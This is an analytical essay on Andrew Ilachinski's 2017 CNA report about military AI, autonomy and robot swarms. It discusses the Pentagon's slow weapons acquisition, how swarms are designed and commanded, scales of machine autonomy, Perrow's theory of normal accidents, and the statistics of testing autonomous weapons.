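# Andrew Ilachinski on military AI, autonomy and swarms

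## The report, its author and its case for change

*AI, Robots, and Swarms* (2017), by Andrew Ilachinski, surveys artificial intelligence and robotics for the US military. It covers the history of drones, machine learning, the mathematics of complex systems, and the Defense Department's rules for buying and testing weapons. Its central claim is that a machine able to choose its own course of action will sometimes surprise the people who deploy it, and that the Pentagon's ways of defining, buying and testing weapons do not account for this.

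Ilachinski is a principal research scientist at CNA, a non-profit research organisation that advises the US Navy and other agencies and posts some of its analysts to military commands. He holds a doctorate in theoretical physics. According to CNA's profile page, *Andrew Ilachinski, Ph.D*, he worked in the early 1990s at the naval air station on Whidbey Island, Washington, where he built a tool for electronic warfare specialists. It used neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. He also wrote two of the earliest agent-based simulations of land combat. From 2017 to 2023 he co-hosted the podcast "AI with AI". His co-host, according to CNA's *AI with AI* page, was David Broyles, who had also approved the report. In October 2017 Ilachinski told the trade site Breaking Defense that AI would do more to human culture than anything in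 history, certainly within his children's lifetime. CNA's older page, *Andrew Ilachinski*, includes the remark.

### What the report set out to do

The report is dated January 2017, and CNA released it that June. Ilachinski calls it exploratory and says it aims to identify technical problems and gaps in analysis, map the opportunities and challenges, and recommend further studies. He wrote it for the Navy and the wider Defense Department, and above all for other analysts, who he hoped would use the report, with its more than 725 footnotes, as a sourcebook.

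A run of AI results in 2016 prompted the report. Ilachinski lists ten, including a program that worked out the rules governing individual robots in a swarm just by watching them. He returns most often to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go. In *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy*, a shorter follow-up from that October, Ilachinski (2017) explains why this win mattered more to him than the chess victory of IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Deep Blue scored positions with a formula that people had written, and it searched seven or eight moves ahead at about 200 million positions a second. That method doesn't work for Go, where looking just three moves ahead takes close to 250 trillion evaluations, compared with roughly two billion in chess.

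AlphaGo's makers instead trained two neural networks, one to recognise good moves and the other good positions. They used about 30 million moves from strong human players, then had the program play itself several million times. It examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had, and none of its programmers knew what rules it used to pick a move. In the second game against Lee, it made a move so strange that he left the room for 15 minutes. Ilachinski expects the same opacity in any weapon built with similar techniques.

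### Automation, autonomy and human control

Autonomy had no agreed definition in 2017, which Ilachinski considers one of the major obstacles to developing autonomous weapons. He distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones, which carry out scripted responses to well-defined tasks, usually in a structured and unchanging setting. An autonomous system composes and selects its own courses of action based on its knowledge of the world, itself and its situation, and it has to cope with events that nobody anticipated before its deployment. He classes self-driving cars and many military weapons as automated, and describes fully autonomous systems as still to come.

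He also sorts weapons by what a person does once the weapon is active. Here he follows Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. Taranis, a British prototype combat drone, could search for, identify and locate targets by itself but could attack only when mission command authorised it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person supervises and can stop it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that defends ships, works this way, and at least 30 countries had supervised defences of this kind by late 2016. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the weapon or can intervene. The Israeli Harpy flies a search pattern over a chosen area and dives into any enemy radar it finds. Ilachinski calls it the only such weapon in service, although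 he also lists it among the supervised ones without explaining why.

The two schemes measure different things, and the Harpy is classified differently under each. It counts as fully autonomous under the directive because no person controls it after launch, but it is merely automated by Ilachinski's own definition because it hunts by criteria that people programmed beforehand. He sees the problem, and remarks that a machine can run without any human and still be simple. The difference still matters for his argument, because his claims about unpredictability concern machines that compose their own actions, and a weapon can operate without a human and not do this.

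### Three premises and a conclusion

Ilachinski bases the study on three propositions he calls tenets. They concern computing power, AI's abilities, and the military's drone purchases.

Ilachinski expects affordable machines to match the raw processing power of the human brain, about 10¹⁶ operations a second, possibly within 10 to 15 years. His estimate of the brain's power, which he gives as a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶, goes back to a 1998 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A Chinese supercomputer had already reached more than nine times the higher figure in 2016, so the forecast is about price. He concedes, fairly, that the precise value does not matter and that nothing magical happens when machines reach it. But the forecast is then of little use, because a buyer can't judge what software can accomplish from a count of operations. In his supporting history, he also mistakenly puts AlphaGo's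 victory less than a decade after Deep Blue's, when the gap was 19 years.

Ilachinski observes that narrow AI systems, each confined to one kind of task, already regularly beat people at image and speech recognition, trivia, chess and Go. This was true, but AI is no longer limited to narrow tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published by the evaluator METR in November 2026, reports that public general-purpose models succeeded half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

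The Defense Department's drone purchases had collapsed, from 1,211 aircraft of five main types in fiscal 2012 to 288 the next year and 54 the year after. Its fiscal 2017 budget included 31. Ilachinski gives two reasons. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had driven the earlier buying, and the existing fleet could meet the remaining need. Industry had also developed most of the technology, which the military then bought in bulk once it saw how useful it was. The Predator descends from the Gnat-750, a drone that General Atomics built as a prototype in the 1980s and the CIA bought for surveillance over Bosnia. The number of aircraft is a crude measure, however, because it counts a hand-launched RQ-11 Raven the same as an RQ-4 Global Hawk, which has the wingspan of an airliner. Total drone spending in fiscal 2017 was still $4.6 billion.

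Ilachinski concludes that military operations research, the quantitative study of how forces fight and what their equipment contributes, has an enormous opportunity. Its practitioners could help the Pentagon understand AI and robotics, act as an impartial go-between for the military and the technology industry, and develop new ways to measure what unmanned systems achieve.

The conclusion does not follow from the tenets alone. If computing gets cheap, AI beats people at many tasks and industry leads, the Pentagon has good reason to learn about commercial AI. But it could do so by hiring engineers, or through an office like the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, which it opened in Silicon Valley in 2015 for roughly this purpose. The tenets don't show that it needs operations analysts in particular. The fall in purchases might even weaken the case for analysts, since a department that buys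 few drones needs less analysis of them. CNA also sells this kind of research, and Ilachinski names CNA as a body that could help the Navy, which casts some doubt on the word "impartial".

The argument lacks a premise about skill, but Ilachinski supplies something like it elsewhere. He writes that the Navy was developing swarms while the analysis of how to fight with them lagged behind. He also holds that autonomous weapons are complex adaptive systems, meaning they have many interacting and adapting parts whose joint behaviour nobody can predict from the parts alone. If he is right, people who simulate such systems for a living can offer something that a software engineer may not. This is a better case than the tenets make, and it does not depend on the forecast about computing power.

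### A slow buyer in a fast market

The most concrete part of the argument concerns how long Pentagon programmes take. On average, they took 91 months, or 7.6 years, from the start of the formal study that compares alternatives to the first operational capability. Information technology programmes, which include most AI purchases, averaged 81 months. Ilachinski points out that civilian researchers went from early experiments with deep learning on graphics processors to beating Lee Sedol at Go in about the same time. Pentagon staff rotate about every three years and a new generation of technology arrives about every two, so an average programme outlasts two sets of managers and nearly four generations of technology. Both averages come from a 2009 study by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, so they were already eight years old when the report appeared.

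Acquisition takes a long time partly because each programme goes through a sequence of stages. A user first identifies a need. Officials then analyse possible solutions, build a prototype to reduce the risk, carry out full engineering development, put the system into production, and support it in service, with reviews along the way. This process suits an aircraft carrier, but it works poorly for a commercial product that already exists and will be obsolete in two years.

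The Pentagon had tried to loosen the process in 2015, when a new instruction offered six programme models, including an accelerated track. Ilachinski complains that none of the six addresses what is peculiar to autonomous weapons. He takes up a proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for a route that skips the usual requirements stage. Officials would use wargames and challenge competitions to find promising technology, buy several rival prototypes in small numbers, and test them from the start.

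Part of that route now exists. In September 2026 the Pentagon announced the winners of its second "Gauntlet", a competition for makers of small drones, and plans to buy about 60,000 drones from them, as Harper reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026). That is about fifty times the fiscal 2012 figure of 1,211, so the decline that Ilachinski took as a premise has reversed, at least in numbers. The change is more modest for larger aircraft. The Air Force aims to have 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters, by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026).

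US Central Command announced the military's first squadron of one-way attack drones in the Middle East in December 2025, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). The headline total of 25,000 systems, which cost about $782 million, consists mostly of defences against drones. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) lists more than 24,000 of these, just over 1,300 attack drones and a little over 100 sea vessels. These counts also don't establish that the systems are autonomous in Ilachinski's sense, because a one-way attack drone can follow a script from launch to impact.

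The rules for buying equipment have also changed, at least on paper. In November 2025 the Pentagon set out to turn its buying process into what it calls the Warfighting Acquisition System. *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy* (Edwards, 2026) describes one result, an Army policy of July 2026 that moves the decision to release equipment to troops to portfolio acquisition executives, who each oversee a group of programmes. In *Why the last tactical mile is crucial to acquisition reform*, CNA's president, McGrady (2026), backed the reform and argued that it must reach users on the front line, where CNA's embedded analysts work.

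The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, is less impressed. Its annual weapons assessment, as summarised by Bennet (2026) in *GAO Report*, found that the Pentagon had not fully carried out its reforms and that immature technologies had delayed deliveries. In December 2026 GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* put the average time to get a new weapon to service members at 12 years. That figure gives no sign of a speed-up, but it does not establish a slowdown from the 91-month average either, because the two averages may start at different points and cover different programmes.

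GAO also compared the armed services' reform plans with practice at leading companies. The plans ensure that stakeholders advise the managers of each portfolio, but they fall short on iterative development and on giving those managers the power to make trade-offs, partly because the services hesitate to give up that power. *Durable Defense* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, describes a bureaucracy that has resisted sustained change through repeated reforms.

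In 2017 Ilachinski wrote that any progress the Pentagon had made came more from workarounds than from changes to the process. That still looks about right nine years later. Cheap drones now arrive quickly through competitions and a special office for unmanned systems, but the ordinary process is still slow.

### Four gaps and ten studies

Ilachinski condenses his findings into four gaps. Commercial and academic AI advances much faster than the Pentagon's buying process is designed for. The Pentagon underestimates how unpredictable autonomous systems are, and its tests suit neither how these systems behave nor what its own directive requires. There is no agreed conceptual framework for autonomy or for how much an operator should trust a machine. Designers work apart from the people who write concepts of operations, the plans for using a system on a mission, so new machines go into plans based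 on human limits. The full report also lists slow acquisition under this last gap, which repeats the point about speed; Ilachinski removed the overlap in the October follow-up.

The ten recommendations are these:

1. Help set up a dialogue between commercial researchers and the Defense Department.
2. Develop a conceptual framework for autonomy that is useful in operations.
3. Devise measures of effectiveness and performance for autonomous systems.
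4. Use agent-based models and other non-traditional simulations to reduce uncertainty.
5. Use wargames to develop new concepts of operations.
6. Develop testing and validation standards that fit autonomous systems.
7. Study how people and machines work together.
8. Study how to integrate increasingly autonomous systems into the force.
9. Examine what autonomy does to cyber risk, for better and worse.
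10. Examine how ethical objections to lethal autonomous weapons, or a ban on them, would affect operations.

All ten are tasks for analysts, and none would change a Pentagon purchasing rule. That is odd given so much evidence that the rules are an obstacle, but understandable from an organisation that produces analysis. Several also draw on Ilachinski's speciality. He wants to use agent-based models to help find the individual rules that produce a desired group behaviour, a problem for which he says no general method exists. He also wants weapons testers to borrow from the methods complexity researchers use to check their simulations.

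## How swarms behave, and how they can be designed and controlled

Ilachinski uses "robotic swarm" to mean a group of more than about ten robots that coordinate by local rules without a central controller. Each robot responds to its surroundings and a few neighbours, without information about the whole group. The group's behaviour is emergent, meaning that it arises from these interactions and is not written into any robot's instructions. Ilachinski had simulated such groups since the 1990s, starting from a program for animating birds.

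### A flock from three rules

Scripting the path of every bird in an animated flock is tedious, and the birds tend to collide. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, programmed the individual bird instead and let the flock take care of itself. His simulated birds, which he called boids, follow three rules:

1. Move toward the centre of the nearby boids.
2. Keep a minimum distance from other boids and from obstacles.
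3. Match the velocity of the nearby boids.

Suppose a boid is flying north on the left edge of a flock, and its neighbours are heading north-east. The pull toward the centre draws it to the right, and matching velocity turns it north-east. If it comes too close to a neighbour, the minimum-distance rule pushes it back out. The program calculates these adjustments for every boid, moves them all a small step, and repeats from the new positions. Although the program only has rules for individual boids, scattered boids soon gather into a flock, which can split around an obstacle and rejoin on the far side.

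Reynolds enjoyed the surprises until he had deadlines to meet, when he complained that "these darn boids seem to have a mind of their own". His program's workload grew with the square of the flock's size, so doubling the number of boids quadrupled the computing. He noticed that real flocks show no such limit on their size, and herring migrate in schools up to 17 miles long. He inferred that a bird pays attention to only a few neighbours, however large the flock. Robots meant to work in large numbers also need to keep track of only a few neighbours each.

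A flock is a simple case of a complex adaptive system. The parts of such a system interact nonlinearly, so a small change can have a large effect, or none until it crosses some threshold. The system can also settle into any one of several fairly stable states depending on where it starts, so researchers run simulations from many starting points. Boids adapt only by responding to their surroundings, but Ilachinski does not require the parts of a complex adaptive system to learn.

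Ilachinski's most striking evidence that simple rules can produce unpredictable behaviour is Rule 110, which governs a row of cells, each black or white. A cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours, so the whole rule fits in a table of eight entries. Yet mathematicians have proved that Rule 110, given a suitable starting row, can work as a general-purpose computer. No general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, so none can tell whether an arbitrary starting row will eventually die out, and the only way to find out is to run it.

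I think this is weaker support than it looks.

The proof needs a row of cells of unlimited length, as Ilachinski concedes in a footnote, and it concerns the indefinite future. A swarm has a limited number of robots and limited battery life, so a computer can simulate it directly. Some simple rules are also easy to predict. Rule 0, from the same family of 256 rules, turns every cell white in one step. The harder problem in predicting a swarm is that the simulation may misrepresent the wind, the sensors or the enemy.

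### From flocking to fighting

In the late 1990s Ilachinski adapted the boids flocking model to simulate combat. His model ISAAC (Irreducible Semi-Autonomous Adaptive Combat) grew out of a project for the Marine Corps, and EINSTein was its successor. Both kept the flocking rules and added others, such as pursue, evade, fight and flee. Ilachinski (1997), in *A Concise User's Guide to ISAAC-FL*, calls ISAAC a "toy model" of land combat. Each agent represents an infantryman, a tank or some other basic unit, and has its own ranges for sensing, moving and firing. Six numerical weights make up its "personality", and a second set replaces them when it is injured.

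In one sample run, each side has 200 fairly aggressive agents and heads for the other's flag. The battle goes through four stages that Ilachinski did not program, though he did program the agents' rules. For the first 20 time steps, the agents jostle for position and advance. From about step 25 to step 70, they fight in a tight cluster near the centre. The cluster then expands quickly, and after step 140 the battle has broken up into small skirmishes across most of the field.

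He built the models as a departure from the Lanchester equations, a standard way to calculate losses in battle. If m and n are the numbers of survivors on the two sides, the equations are:

dm/dt = −b·n

dn/dt = −a·m

Here a and b are the rates at which a single fighter on side m and side n, respectively, puts opponents out of action. Each side therefore loses people in proportion to the number of enemies still fighting. If 100 fighters meet 50 of equal skill, the difference between the squares of their numbers stays constant at 7,500, and the larger side wins with about 87 left. The result is the same whether the 50 are on a hilltop or in a swamp, unless the analyst adjusts the rates by hand.

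Ilachinski objects that such equations treat everyone on a side as identical and leave out space. More elaborate versions add movement but still treat the troops as a continuous fluid. In a later study, CNA criticizes many combat models for using Lanchester-type equations where the equations' assumptions don't hold, and recommends agent-based models for further insight. The study isn't independent support, because CNA built EINSTein, but its criticism of the equations is sound.

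Agent-based models have a different weakness. Ilachinski says that they explain rather than predict, and compares them with evolutionary theory, which accounts for the diversity of species without forecasting any particular one. Analysts use them to explore what could plausibly happen and to find rules that are enough to produce a pattern. But Ilachinski notes that different rules can produce much the same pattern. A model that reproduces a battle therefore shows one way it could have happened, but the real soldiers may have behaved differently. He calls the standards for checking these models "less than satisfactory, at best". One method is to compare the results of two independently built models, but both could contain the same mistake.

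### What a swarm gains, and what it costs

The case for swarms is that robots can divide a job and work on it in parallel, act in several places at once, sense a wider area than a single machine, and carry on when some of them fail. One of Ilachinski's demonstrations is an experiment from the 1990s in which simple robots wandered at random around a pen littered with objects. The robots did not communicate, and the chance that one would pick up or put down an object depended on how many similar objects it had met, yet they sorted the objects into clusters. A central planner could have done the job faster, but it would have needed a map of the objects and a way to deal with any that had moved.

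Harvard's TERMES robots (2014) build towers and pyramids from foam bricks. Each robot reacts to the bricks already in place, and building continues even if a few robots break down. The same rules can in principle run on five robots or 500. Also in 2014, a team at Eötvös University in Hungary flew drones outdoors as a coordinated flock without a central computer. The drones could queue to pass through a gap in a wall. The team had to cope with drifting GPS signals, slow reactions and unreliable radio.

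None of these robots faced an opponent, and a swarm can tolerate a few random breakdowns more easily than losses an opponent has chosen or jamming that affects every robot at once.

Ilachinski lists three drawbacks of swarms. Robots can get in each other's way by colliding or blocking each other's sensors. A robot that can't determine its neighbours' planned actions may compete with them instead of cooperating. A swarm may still be expensive even if each robot is cheap, because the total cost includes training, maintenance and operators. He leaves open whether many simple vehicles are better value than a few capable ones. In his eighth recommendation, he asks analysts to study this question and to look for missions that no crewed force performs today. His candidates include a surveillance network that repairs its own gaps and a jammer spread across many aircraft.

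### Finding the rules

A designer has to work backwards from the behaviour the group should show to the rules each robot should follow. Ilachinski wrote that, as of November 2016, no general method existed for doing this. A simulation runs only in the other direction, from the robots' rules to the group's behaviour.

Most designers used trial and error. They wrote rules, watched what the group did, and adjusted the rules until the group did what they wanted. The rules might treat robots as particles that attract and repel each other. Trial and error is simple but takes a lot of patience, and success in the cases a designer has tried is weak evidence that the rules will work in others.

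Reinforcement learning automates the trials. The robots try actions, receive rewards or penalties, and gradually favour the actions that are rewarded. Dividing the reward among the robots is difficult. Suppose 20 robots find a missing vehicle in nine minutes instead of ten. The robot that found it may just have been lucky, while the others helped by ruling out empty ground. If the training rewards only the finder, the robots may all crowd into the most likely spot.

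Evolutionary search finds rules by scoring many sets of them, keeping the best, combining and mutating those, and repeating. ISAAC already had a version of this. The user chose what mattered, such as reaching the enemy flag quickly or losing few soldiers, and the program evolved a personality for that mission. Testing every combination was impossible, because Ilachinski counts roughly 28 parameters, and trying just ten values of each would take 10²⁸ runs. But evolutionary search may never find a good answer. ISAAC also evolved its personalities against an opponent whose own personality was fixed, so they might do badly against one that changed its tactics.

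Both automatic methods use a lot of computing power, which is a smaller obstacle now than in 2016. But the designer still has to decide which conditions to include, and Ilachinski notes that any list of them will be incomplete.

His fourth recommendation is to use agent-based models for this work. The case for it is stronger than his record with combat models might suggest, because a simulation can run the same rules that were programmed into the robots, whereas ISAAC's rules were guesses about how soldiers behave. Using the robots' actual rules removes a large source of error, though modelers must still guess at the weather and the enemy.

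Wargames, the subject of the fifth recommendation, could help the military explore counters to an enemy's autonomous systems and train people to work with machines. The simulations should come before the wargames, because if nobody knows how a swarm will react to jamming, the umpire has to make something up, and the players will learn the umpire's assumptions.

### One operator, many robots

Even a well-designed swarm needs someone to direct it. Ilachinski describes the operator's workload using a scheme that Lewis introduced in *Human interaction with multiple remote robots* (2013). Lewis adapted it from a computer science measure of how the time to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The figures below are illustrative and assume that each robot, command or pair of robots takes the operator 30 seconds.

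| How the operator works | 10 robots | 50 robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attends to each robot in turn | 5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Gives one command to a self-coordinating swarm | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Coordinates every pair of robots | 45 pairs, 22.5 minutes | 1,225 pairs, over 10 hours |

An operator can attend to robots one at a time when they are searching independently. But with 50 robots, each must be able to work alone for almost 25 minutes between turns. Adding operators helps in proportion to their number. The work grows much faster when each robot's actions must depend on the others. In one study that Ilachinski cites, people directing robots that pushed a box together soon had little time for anything else.

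A single command for the whole swarm is the attractive option and makes very large swarms conceivable. It works only if the robots can coordinate themselves, which brings back the problem of finding the rules they should follow and shifts work from the operator to the designer. In 2016, there was also no validated method for human control of robot teams that was at once scalable, flexible and adaptive.

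### Giving orders to a swarm

Ilachinski describes four approaches, all of which try to let the operator treat the swarm as one thing.

In control by behaviours, the operator chooses from a set of actions that the robots can already perform, such as loitering or rallying at a point. The operator can also steer one robot and have the others follow it, or use it as a "predator" that drives them away, which is better for splitting a group. Control by behaviours is the most direct approach and suits simple missions. It gets harder as the mission or the swarm grows, because the operator has to foresee how a small change will spread through the group. Relying on one leader also loses some of the tolerance of losses that makes a swarm attractive.

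An operator can control a swarm through policies, setting goals and limits and leaving the robots to choose their actions. For example, the operator might order the robots to watch a valley and stay out of a village. This is less work for the operator, but someone has to devise a language for writing policies that is precise enough for machines and simple enough for a person who doesn't program.

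Swarm playbooks work like those in American football. The operator calls a play, and every robot already has an assigned part. This should reduce radio traffic, which matters when an enemy is jamming communications. The obvious limit is that some situations may not fit any play.

A proxy agent is software that sits between the operator and the swarm and negotiates on the robots' behalf. Ilachinski describes it only briefly. It could make the operator's job much easier, but it would add another system whose decisions the operator has to understand.

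Behaviours are probably enough for a mission with reliable communications and a few standard tasks. Policies and playbooks look better suited to combat, where the operator may lose contact for long periods.

Under any of these approaches, a sensible order can do harm if it comes at the wrong moment, so an operator sometimes does best to wait. Suppose an operator tells a flock to turn left, and the order reaches the front half first. Before the rear half has turned, a second order sends everyone right. The halves are now on different headings and drawing apart. Once they are out of each other's range, the rule that pulls neighbours together no longer connects them, and the flock stays split. Nagavalli, Luo and Sycara (2014), whom Ilachinski cites, found that badly timed commands could break up a swarm in this way. Walker and colleagues (2012) found in an experiment that delay made a foraging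 swarm perform worse, but that operators did better if they could predict what the swarm was about to do.

### Many drones or one swarm

In a swarm, each drone changes what it does in response to what its neighbours do. A drone light show can hold thousands of aircraft in formation without being a swarm, because each one follows a path that a computer planned beforehand.

The attack drones that the Pentagon has sent to the Middle East, and the small ones it plans to buy, could all fly individually. Adam Ropelewski reports in Modern War Journal's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026) that both Russia and Ukraine use AI to help drones identify, track and attack targets, and to counter enemy drones. A single drone can do any of these things without coordinating with others.

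He also finds no evidence that any country has used an AI-enabled weapon without a human in the loop. He bases this broad claim on only a few news reports, and it must exclude older weapons such as the Harpy.

In the same issue, Treston Wheat and David Kirichenko describe the drone war in Ukraine in terms of "industrialized attrition". If that is right, the Lanchester equations may describe much of it better than EINSTein does, since drones flown singly and lost in large numbers come close to the equations' assumptions. Smaller groups of drones may still coordinate, but mass production is much better documented than self-organisation and can be explained without Ilachinski's theory of emergence.

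### A critic of the swarm

In *Visions of Swarming Robots*, Crogan objects to the way military planners imagine swarms. He criticises *The Coming Swarm*, a 2014 report by Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, the think tank whose purchasing proposal Ilachinski took up. Crogan points out that Scharre's illustrations show ships, tanks and robots on a bare map, with no villages, farmers or buses, and that the report has no substantial discussion of how to tell combatants from civilians. He also expects soldiers to lose skills they no longer practise, including judging who is an enemy.

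A defender of swarms could answer that many of their uses don't involve choosing human targets. A swarm can jam radar or search for mines, and a person can still make every decision to fire even if the swarm coordinates its own flight. In a passage that Crogan quotes, Scharre himself warned of "flash wars" between autonomous systems and wanted humans in the loop for decisions about force. The complaint about civilians also applies less to Ilachinski, who asks whether robots will be able to tell military from civilian targets and use force proportionately.

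Crogan's point about supervision is better. Scharre expects people to oversee the swarm with "common sense", and Crogan asks how they will know what is happening if events move faster than they can follow. Keeping a person in the loop does not answer this, because it brings back the workload the swarm was supposed to remove. One command may be enough to send 50 drones into an area, but if they find 50 possible targets and a person takes 30 seconds over each, the decisions take 25 minutes. The commander then has to slow the swarm down, add more people, or let people approve targets in batches with less thought about each.

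## Why autonomous weapons are hard to measure, test and trust

If people can't check every decision a group of weapons makes, they usually test the weapons to judge whether to rely on them. Testers first have to decide what to measure, but in 2017 Ilachinski found no agreed way to describe a weapon's autonomy. He also thought the Pentagon's tests suited conventional machines better than ones that choose their own actions.

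### A scale with ten levels

The best-known scale of autonomy comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater machines. It has ten levels:

1. The person does the whole job and gives the computer only a finished decision to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person can ignore.
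4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to take it.
5. The computer selects an action and takes it if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job, then always tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it decides the person should know.
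10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person.

The full CNA report uses a later wording of the scale and mistakenly prints the same text, about a limited time to veto, for levels 6 and 7. The difference is large for a weapon, because a person can still prevent an attack at level 6 but is told about it afterwards at level 7.

Even the correct scale leaves out the mission and the setting. A ship's Phalanx gun can run at the same level of autonomy in mid-ocean and beside a busy airport, but telling a missile from other air traffic is much easier in mid-ocean. A single number also hides differences between one machine's functions. The Taranis prototype searched for targets by itself but needed permission to attack, so it would score high for searching and low for firing. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with this in 2000 by rating four functions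 separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

### Scoring the mission and the setting

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement agency, tried to include the context in a framework called ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), which it introduced in 2004. Evaluators score the mission's complexity, the environment's difficulty, and the machine's independence from people. Each score combines several measures, such as terrain, weather and radio interference for the environment. A weighted average of the scores gives an overall level.

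The result depends heavily on the weights. Suppose robot A scores 8 for mission, 2 for environment and 8 for independence, while robot B scores 6 on all three. With equal weights, they tie at 6. If the environment counts for half the total and the other two for a quarter each, A falls to 5 and ranks below B. If independence counts for half, A rises to 6.5 and ranks above B. ALFUS offers no objective way to choose among these weightings.

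It also allows up to 1,000 combinations, from ten levels on each of three axes, which is more detail than most buyers could use. It treats more autonomy as better, although a remotely controlled robot may be better for disabling a bomb. Two Army researchers, Durst and Gray, judged it "too vague and too complex" for testing in 2014, and by 2017 its development had stalled.

In 2012 the Defense Science Board recommended that the Pentagon abandon levels of autonomy. It proposed instead describing how people and machines divide decisions at each rank and each stage of a mission, and the trade-offs involved. For example, a machine that follows a plan efficiently may be slow to detect that the plan no longer applies. Ilachinski's second recommendation is that analysts build on both this proposal and ALFUS, and his third is that they develop measures of effectiveness for autonomous systems.

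The measures look more urgent than the framework. Testers can count how often a drone picks the wrong vehicle, or time how long an operator takes to stop it, without a universal definition of autonomy. A shared framework would make programmes easier to compare, but after more than a decade ALFUS had not produced one that testers could use.

### Normal accidents

Ilachinski draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) to argue that complex weapons will surprise their users. Perrow classified technologies along two dimensions. Interactions are linear if one step leads to the next in a visible order, and complex if parts affect each other in ways that operators neither expect nor see. Coupling is loose if operators have time to pause and improvise, and tight if one failure quickly causes the next. A dam is tightly coupled but has fairly linear interactions. A university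 has complex interactions but loose coupling, so a problem in one department rarely spreads to the others. A nuclear power plant has both complex interactions and tight coupling.

Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow called such accidents "normal", even if they are rare, because they follow from how the system is built. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add new interactions.

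An autonomous weapon can easily have both properties. Its sensors, learned software, radio links and neighbouring weapons affect each other, and it may fire within seconds. But the claim that accidents will happen doesn't give their rate, and a commander needs to know whether to expect one in a hundred missions or one in a million. Coupling is also partly a design choice. A surveillance drone can be designed to fly home when its sensors give conflicting readings, which gives it slack that a missile defence gun lacks.

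Research on high-reliability organisations challenges Perrow's theory more directly. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied US aircraft carriers, where young crews land jets on a crowded deck among fuel and explosives. Serious accidents were rare, though Perrow's theory would suggest frequent disasters. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks, and a rule that even the most junior sailor could halt a landing.

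In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories against the safety record of US nuclear weapons and found a series of near misses that fitted Perrow's better. The carrier evidence also applies poorly to autonomous weapons, because much of the safety on carriers came from people who noticed something odd and stopped the work. Carrier crews also practise daily in conditions close to those of real operations, whereas an autonomous weapon may not face a determined enemy until war.

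Perrow's theory is a reason to expect some accidents from a large fleet of autonomous weapons over a long enough time, but it doesn't establish how many there will be or how bad. Designers can limit the damage by restricting a weapon's range, ammunition and time in the air, even if they can't foresee what will go wrong.

### Four obstacles to testing

Ilachinski gives four reasons why existing tests fall short: the machine can be in too many states, its surroundings change, new behaviour emerges from its interactions, and scripted tests don't capture an operator's trust. In the full CNA report, he takes these from a Pentagon working group whose findings appeared in June 2015. This somewhat undercuts his claim that the Pentagon underestimated unpredictability, because its own researchers had described the problem a year and a half before he did. However, the people who ran weapons programmes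 had not changed their practice.

The number of states to test doubles with each yes-or-no condition that affects a weapon's behaviour, such as whether the satellite signal is working or a vehicle is moving. Forty such conditions give 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion, and a computer that simulates 1,000 of them a second would take about 35 years. A thousand such computers would finish in under two weeks, but with ten more conditions they would take nearly 36 years.

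Changing surroundings make this worse, because the machine's actions affect what it senses next. A ground robot that turns left to avoid rubble sees a different street from one that turns right. Testers can't list the inputs in advance, so they have to test the machine and its environment together.

Testers can learn only so much about a system from its parts, because some behaviour emerges only when the parts interact. Fifty drones that each pass a test may still block each other's sensors when they fly as a group. The Pentagon normally certified whole systems and verified them only after integration, when an error could be too expensive to fix.

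Still, some properties can be established without trying every case. If a mechanical switch cuts power to the trigger, an engineer can show that the weapon won't fire with the switch off, whatever the other 39 conditions are. Software tools can also prove some properties of neural networks, such as that no small change to a particular input will alter the output. An annual competition for these tools held its sixth round in 2025. But the tools need a mathematical statement of the property, and nobody has one for "this vehicle is an ambulance".

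### What 3,000 trials can establish

Engineers can use sampling to test properties they can't prove. If a weapon fails in a fraction p of missions, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, however many possible states there are. If p is 0.1% and n is 3,000, this chance is about 5%. So a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 representative trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

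This is a strong reply to the argument from 2⁴⁰ cases, and Ilachinski should have dealt with it. But bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Even a rate of 0.1% may be too high. If the 60,000 small drones that the Pentagon plans to buy each flew one mission at that rate, about 60 would fail.

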